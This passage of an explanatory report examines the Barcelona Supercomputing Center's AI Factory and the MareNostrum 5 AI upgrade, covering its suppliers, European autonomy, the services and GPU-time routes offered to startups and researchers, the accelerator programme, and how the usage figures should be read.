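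The AI upgrade could be confused with the small "next generation" accelerated partition of 6 petaflops in the original plan for MareNostrum 5. In October 2025, Vicente listed that partition as still to come, separately from the "AI factories partition", so the opening of one would not mean that the other had opened.

### The experimental platform

The partners do not appear to have announced a supplier, a design or an opening date for the experimental platform, the third part of BSC's proposal. The January 2026 contract announcements do not mention it, and Vicente did not include it among the coming additions to MareNostrum 5. It has its own funding from Horizon Europe, so the partners can buy it separately.

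The experimental platform has a budget of €1.28 million, which would pay for about 20 GPUs at the upgrade's average cost per GPU. This is enough for engineers to compare a few new types of chip or for a company to try out a prototype, but not to train a large model. BSC has also installed a quantum computer from the Barcelona company Qilimanjaro, which NVIDIA mentioned in the same June announcement. That machine came through a different EuroHPC programme and is separate from the experimental platform.

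### European autonomy and foreign suppliers

Fujitsu presented the upgrade as a means of "safeguarding the continent's technological independence" in AI. This claim is questionable because most of the main suppliers are not European. NVIDIA, Supermicro, IBM and VAST are American, and Fsas belongs to a Japanese group. Telefónica, the only European company among the main suppliers, provides integration and support.

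Europe's industrial role is smaller in the AI upgrade than in the original MareNostrum 5. For the upgrade, EuroHPC JU chose a consortium whose computing hardware comes from American companies. The original system also relied heavily on foreign technology, including Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and servers from the Chinese company Lenovo, but the French company Eviden built its accelerated partition.

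Barcelona is not the only site that relies on NVIDIA. The company says its technology powers over 90% of Europe's "AI factory buildout", which includes sites outside EuroHPC. A shortage of its chips, a price rise or a change in American export rules would therefore affect most of the network at once. Switching suppliers would also be slow, because many AI programs depend on NVIDIA's software.

The case for the upgrade rests on European control of the machine. Public bodies pay for it, BSC runs it in Barcelona, and EuroHPC JU and the partner countries decide who may use it. A European company can train a model there without sending its data to an American cloud provider, which could also raise its prices or close the company's account. Rojas describes the wider European aim as infrastructure that does not depend entirely on American cloud companies.

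The upgrade makes Europe more autonomous by giving it more control over access to computing power, but Europe still depends on foreign companies for spare parts, software updates and the next generation of chips. EuroHPC JU addresses this dependence separately by funding research into European processors and software, though the upgrade does little to create demand for them.

Fujitsu's claim that the upgrade will let European startups compete "on equal terms" with American rivals is plausible for a small company that needs a few dozen or a few hundred GPUs, because free time on modern hardware could match what an American startup rents. But about 2,000 GPUs shared among users from across Europe are too few to compete with the largest American AI companies, which train their models on clusters of hundreds of thousands.

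## Services and access for startups, small companies and researchers

The BSC AI Factory has been serving users since April 2025, so far on the older parts of MareNostrum 5. Its services are free for startups, SMEs and public bodies until March 2028, according to Barcelona Supercomputing Center. That is three years from the launch, the same length of support that EuroHPC JU offered each factory in its original call. BSC provides advice and training, while EuroHPC JU runs the main application system for GPU time.

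### From first contact to feedback

A health startup might want to fine-tune a language model to summarise medical records, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. The founders would first fill in a short online form about their sector, their problem and the help they want. *Enhancing companies' readiness for an AI-driven future* (Sanz, 2025) promised users a response by the next business day.

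According to EuroHPC JU, an account manager then interviews the founders. BSC trains these managers to spot uses for AI in startups, SMEs and public bodies. They check whether the startup is eligible and how mature its plans are. The result is a "One-Page Diagnosis" of its needs, technical skills, data and experience with AI. A startup could learn, for example, that its records need months of cleaning before a GPU would be useful.

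After a startup registers, BSC proposes a package of services with a scope, a duration and expected results. Both sides sign a simplified agreement and hold a kickoff meeting, where the startup gets a named support contact. BSC monitors the work and asks for feedback at the end, according to BSC AI Factory's *Your Journey Starts Here*. BSC promises only a response by the next day, so the full process takes longer.

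The help on offer depends on how ready the user is to work with AI. In March 2026 Sanz Ausàs set out three levels:

- Low readiness: training, co-working space and "level 4" support.
- Medium readiness: training, co-working space, support at levels 1 and 2, and access to computing, software and data.
- High readiness: the same as medium, plus level 3 support.

The support numbers are confusing because level 4 goes to beginners. Level 4 is probably introductory help and level 3 specialist help. In Sanz's earlier slides, students get only level 4, while researchers get level 3, which Sanz calls "high level".

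A startup whose engineers have already trained models would probably count as medium or high. A clinic with an idea but no programmers would start with a course. Training beginners first makes sense because they can easily waste GPU time, but it partly conflicts with EuroHPC JU's rules, which reserve one access route for newcomers.

### The 24 services

BSC's catalogue of January 2026 contains 24 services. The table follows Sanz Ausàs's grouping.

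| Group | Services |
|---|---|
| Computing | Access to computing; onboarding; high-level technical support |
| Data | Finding data; data stewardship; data as a service; publishing models and datasets |
| AI development advice | Fine-tuning; benchmarking; prompt engineering; retrieval-augmented generation |
| Trustworthy AI | Ethical and legal self-assessment; trustworthiness advice |
| Tailored help | Bespoke AI services; healthcare; climate; briefings on language technology |
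| Training | Courses; online modules |
| Community | Events and joint marketing; incubation space |
| Introductory services | First briefing and assessment; AI maturity questionnaire; certificates |

The development advice could save the health startup the most money. Besides fine-tuning a model, the startup could try prompt engineering, which means writing better instructions for the model, or retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software looks up relevant documents before the model answers. If the startup mainly needs answers based on current clinical guidelines, retrieval may work better, because staff can replace an outdated guideline without retraining anything. Benchmarking, which compares models on the same set of tests, would show which approach makes fewer mistakes.

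Data stewardship generally covers organising and documenting data so that others can use them properly, which is very important for patient records. In the ethical and legal self-assessment, consultants help a company examine its own system. This is useful preparation, but a startup selling a medical product would still need any approval the law requires.

Health and climate were the only target sectors with their own entries in the catalogue. Companies in finance, law, energy and media could still use the general services. BSC planned to cover these sectors with "sectoral hubs", which it expected to account for 40% of demand.

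The partners also provide workspace outside Barcelona. A free incubation programme in Porto began on 5 October 2026 and runs until 30 March 2027 (Botelho, 2026, *Startups e PME já se podem candidatar ao programa de incubação*).

### GPU time for companies

EuroHPC JU offers companies three routes to its AI machines: Playground, Fast Lane and Large Scale. It measures computing time in GPU hours, or one GPU running for an hour. The terms for the first two routes come from EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) and *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*. The Large Scale terms come from Granted's *EuroHPC JU Large Scale Access to AI Factories for Industrial AI Innovation*, a grants site's copy of the EuroHPC JU call. The Playground allowance comes from *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025), a presentation by IT4I, the Czech supercomputing centre, but the layout leaves some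 doubt about which route the figure belongs to.

| Route | Intended users | GPU hours | Duration | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Newcomers, startups, SMEs | Probably 5,000 | 1–3 months | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Startups and SMEs that know supercomputers | Up to 50,000 | 1–3 months | 4 working days |
| Large Scale | Companies with large AI projects | More than 50,000 | 3, 6 or 12 months | 10 working days after a cut-off date |

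The health startup would probably start with Playground. Its 5,000 GPU hours would run one four-GPU node of MareNostrum 5 for 52 days, enough to fine-tune a small or medium-sized model several times. The startup can submit a brief application at any time. EuroHPC JU checks its eligibility and technical needs, and takes applicants in order of arrival, without competition between them. Fast Lane also has no cut-off dates, and its maximum allocation would run about 23 GPUs continuously for three months. Large Scale has two cut-offs a month, and outside experts review the proposals.

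On the first two routes, a company can request time on only one machine, and the AI Factory that hosts that machine provides the technical support. A Spanish startup that chose the machine in Bologna, for example, would get support from the Italian factory.

Startups and SMEs working on AI get this time free, while other industrial users can pay for what they use, according to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*. The OECD's *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU)* (2026) describes the scheme as an "in-kind compute subsidy". Startups receive machine time but still have to pay their own engineers. In return, users must acknowledge the machine in related publications, contribute to events and submit a report when their time ends, according to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs*.

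The same FAQs list 44 eligible countries, including the United Kingdom, Israel and Tunisia. But that list applies to the EU's share of machines acquired before 2020, so the terms for the upgraded MareNostrum 5 may differ for companies outside the EU. Winners of certain awards from the European Innovation Council's accelerator, an EU funding scheme for startups, get priority access without further evaluation, according to Adra. Industrial projects can together use up to 30% of EuroHPC JU's share of access time.

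Large projects face a tighter limit in Barcelona. EuroHPC JU set a maximum of 339,000 GPU hours a month on MareNostrum 5's accelerated partition, equivalent to running about 460 GPUs continuously, or a tenth of the partition. It also limited each proposal to 4,644,864 GPU hours and calculated that a project of that size would take at least 12 months, but at the monthly limit it would take nearly 14 months, longer than the route allows.

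By autumn 2026, EuroHPC JU had announced on its Large Scale page that MareNostrum and the GPU partition of LUMI, in Finland, were closed to new allocations because of "exceptionally high demand", and advised applicants to choose another machine. The notice may not apply to the two smaller routes. If the monthly limit covers all Large Scale projects together, as its wording suggests, one very large project could use it up for a year, so a handful of companies might have filled Barcelona's allowance.

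### Researchers, public bodies and national calls

Academic researchers and public bodies cannot use the three industrial routes. EuroHPC JU directs them to a separate route, described in its *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025). Companies can also use this route if they belong to a research project funded by an EU programme such as Horizon Europe.

This route has a cut-off about every two months, and the next is on 11 December 2026. Experts judge each proposal on excellence, innovation and impact, and the quality of its plan. Successful applicants get access within a month of the cut-off and keep it for six months. According to IT4I, allocations range from 20,000 to 90,000 node hours. At four GPUs per node, the smallest allocation is 80,000 GPU hours, which is more than the Fast Lane maximum.

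EuroHPC JU's conventional routes for large scientific projects take longer than a month. Peer review takes four months for "regular" access and six for "extreme scale", according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026). Researchers who only want to test or develop code can get a fixed amount of computing time within two weeks of a monthly cut-off.

EuroHPC JU intends the science route for scientific research. It suits a public hospital studying whether a model can detect a disease, but is less suitable for a city council that wants to run a chatbot for residents. The council could still get free advice and training from BSC.

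Three of the four partner countries also have their own calls, as listed in BSC AI Factory's *HPC Access*. The Spanish Supercomputing Network selects research and innovation projects three times a year, typically for four months each. In the first half of 2026, AI Factory users also got access to ordinary processors through the network, because the factory offered only the accelerated partition. TÜBİTAK runs competitive calls for Turkish projects. The InovIA initiative in Portugal gives startups and SMEs free time on MareNostrum 5 and on Deucalion, the country's EuroHPC machine. BSC lists no equivalent for Romania.

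### The accelerator and its first companies

BSC tested more intensive support in a pilot with 14 projects, which ended with a demonstration day on 10 December 2025. Rojas reported that three companies were named "AI Champions" that day. OneCareAI works on detecting atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and Avatia builds AI assistants for pharmaceutical sales teams.

The third, Qatium, is the clearest example of a possible commercial result. More than 250 utilities in 16 countries use its software to manage water networks. A newer part of the product, Neural Water Intelligence, relies on the company's own AI models, trained on MareNostrum 5, and is in early production. The 250 utilities are customers of the wider platform, so Qatium was already an established business, which makes it harder to tell how much the free computing time contributed.

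The full programme opened in October 2026 with room for 100 startups, seven times as many as the pilot. It lasts 14 weeks and has €2.3 million in funding, or €23,000 per company, according to Catalan News' *Barcelona Supercomputing Center launches AI accelerator for 100 startups* (2026). Participants work from Barcelona, Bilbao, Madrid or Málaga and get time on MareNostrum 5, technical and business mentoring, and introductions to large international companies. The programme is for "advanced-stage" projects in any sector from across Spain, with special attention to fields such as health, finance and law.

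Applications closed on 9 November. The 14-week programme cannot finish before mid-February 2027, so no one can have graduated from it yet.

Since October, startups have also had access to some of the factory's services through the website of NVIDIA Inception, the chipmaker's support programme for startups. Inception also offers online courses, business mentoring and contacts with investors. This arrangement makes it easy for BSC to find companies that already work with AI. NVIDIA benefits too, because startups that build products with its software are likely to keep buying its chips. All three AI Champions belong to Inception and use NVIDIA software.

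BSC is also offering 38 startups a place to exhibit at 4YFN, the startup event at the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona, in March 2027. Applicants must be registered in the EU, be less than ten years old and have AI at the core of their business. They can apply until 7 December 2026, according to BSC AI Factory's *STARTUP POD PROGRAMME AT 4YFN* (2026).

### What the usage figures count

BSC presented its first substantial results at a review on 20 January 2026. Sanz Ausàs reported:

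- 505 services provided;
- 314 training participants, with 87% satisfaction;
- 92 EuroHPC projects evaluated, across the three industrial routes;
- 14 projects selected for the pilot;
- 31 InovIA vouchers.

By October 2026 the first figure had passed 800, according to Rojas. These numbers measure activity. A "service" in the catalogue may be an introductory briefing, a questionnaire, a certificate or access to thousands of GPU hours. A company that took the first three could add three to the total without running a program on MareNostrum 5. The 92 projects are those BSC evaluated, and some may not have received computing time.

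The pace seems to have slowed. BSC delivered more than 50 services a month up to the January review and about 33 a month from then until October. The comparison is rough because "more than 800" is rounded and may date from before October. BSC could also have replaced short briefings with larger services, in which case a lower count would not mean less work.

BSC had expected the pace to rise. In the same presentation, Sanz Ausàs projected 3,000 services but gave no target date. The increase was to come from new staff, the sectoral hubs, tools that cut the time per service by 30%, and the One-Page Diagnosis. If BSC meant March 2028, when the guarantee of free services ends, it would need to provide almost 130 services a month from October 2026, nearly four times the recent rate. Sanz had earlier given a target of up to 2,000 users by 2027. The published totals for services do not measure progress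 towards that target, because one user can receive several services.

### Do companies want what the factory offers?

The most detailed outside assessment is *The European Union's AI Factories* (Lemke and Schneider, 2025), a study of the first 13 factories written for interface, a think tank. Lemke and Schneider concluded that the factories were well suited to research and medium-sized models. They expected businesses to use them mainly to test ideas and fine-tune existing models, and thought this would not be enough to boost commercial AI on a large scale.

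The study listed BSC's consortium among those led by government organisations, which it argued may be unable to connect a factory to the needs of startups and SMEs. It also classed the consortium as having no university or research partner, which is puzzling because BSC is itself a research centre and Romania's member is a research institute. Still, none of the four institutions representing the partner countries is a company or a business association. The accelerator and the link with Inception, which both came a year after the study, partly fill that gap.

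Lemke and Schneider's other main objection is that AI Factories are less flexible than commercial cloud providers. A company that rents GPUs from a cloud provider can add more immediately and keep them for as long as it pays. At an AI Factory, it has to apply, predict its needs and stop after a fixed period, then apply again if the work overruns. They suggest that the factories help successful projects move to commercial providers.

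EuroHPC JU describes its access routes as fast, with "minimal administrative overhead". Applicants get a decision within two or four working days, which largely resolves the complaint about waiting, at least for small projects on a machine with spare capacity. Fast Lane access ends after three months, so it does not help a startup that has finished its model and needs to serve customers every day.

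*AI and Supercomputing for Real Impact*, a February 2026 brochure from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC), makes the center's case for the factory. It argues that most startups and small companies lack the computing power to train demanding models. Yet a page later it states that the challenge "is no longer access to data, models or computing power" but turning AI into useful products. Both claims can be true for different companies. But if the second problem is more common, the factory's advisers matter more than its new GPUs, and the budget gives the advisers far less money.

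The closure of MareNostrum 5 to new large projects is evidence that the machine is not standing idle, as some feared it would. It is weaker evidence of broad demand, because a few big users could have caused the closure.

In May 2024, weeks before the law on AI Factories, the European Court of Auditors, the EU's financial watchdog, criticised the Commission for monitoring EU-funded AI projects poorly and investing without clear numerical goals, according to Agence Europe's *European Court of Auditors criticises Commission's AI policy*. BSC does have numerical goals, but they are for users and services. It would be more useful to measure the GPU hours that startups and SMEs actually used, the number of products that reached customers, and the number of companies that went on to pay for computing themselves. EuroHPC JU could collect much of this through the report it already requires from each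 user at the end of an allocation.
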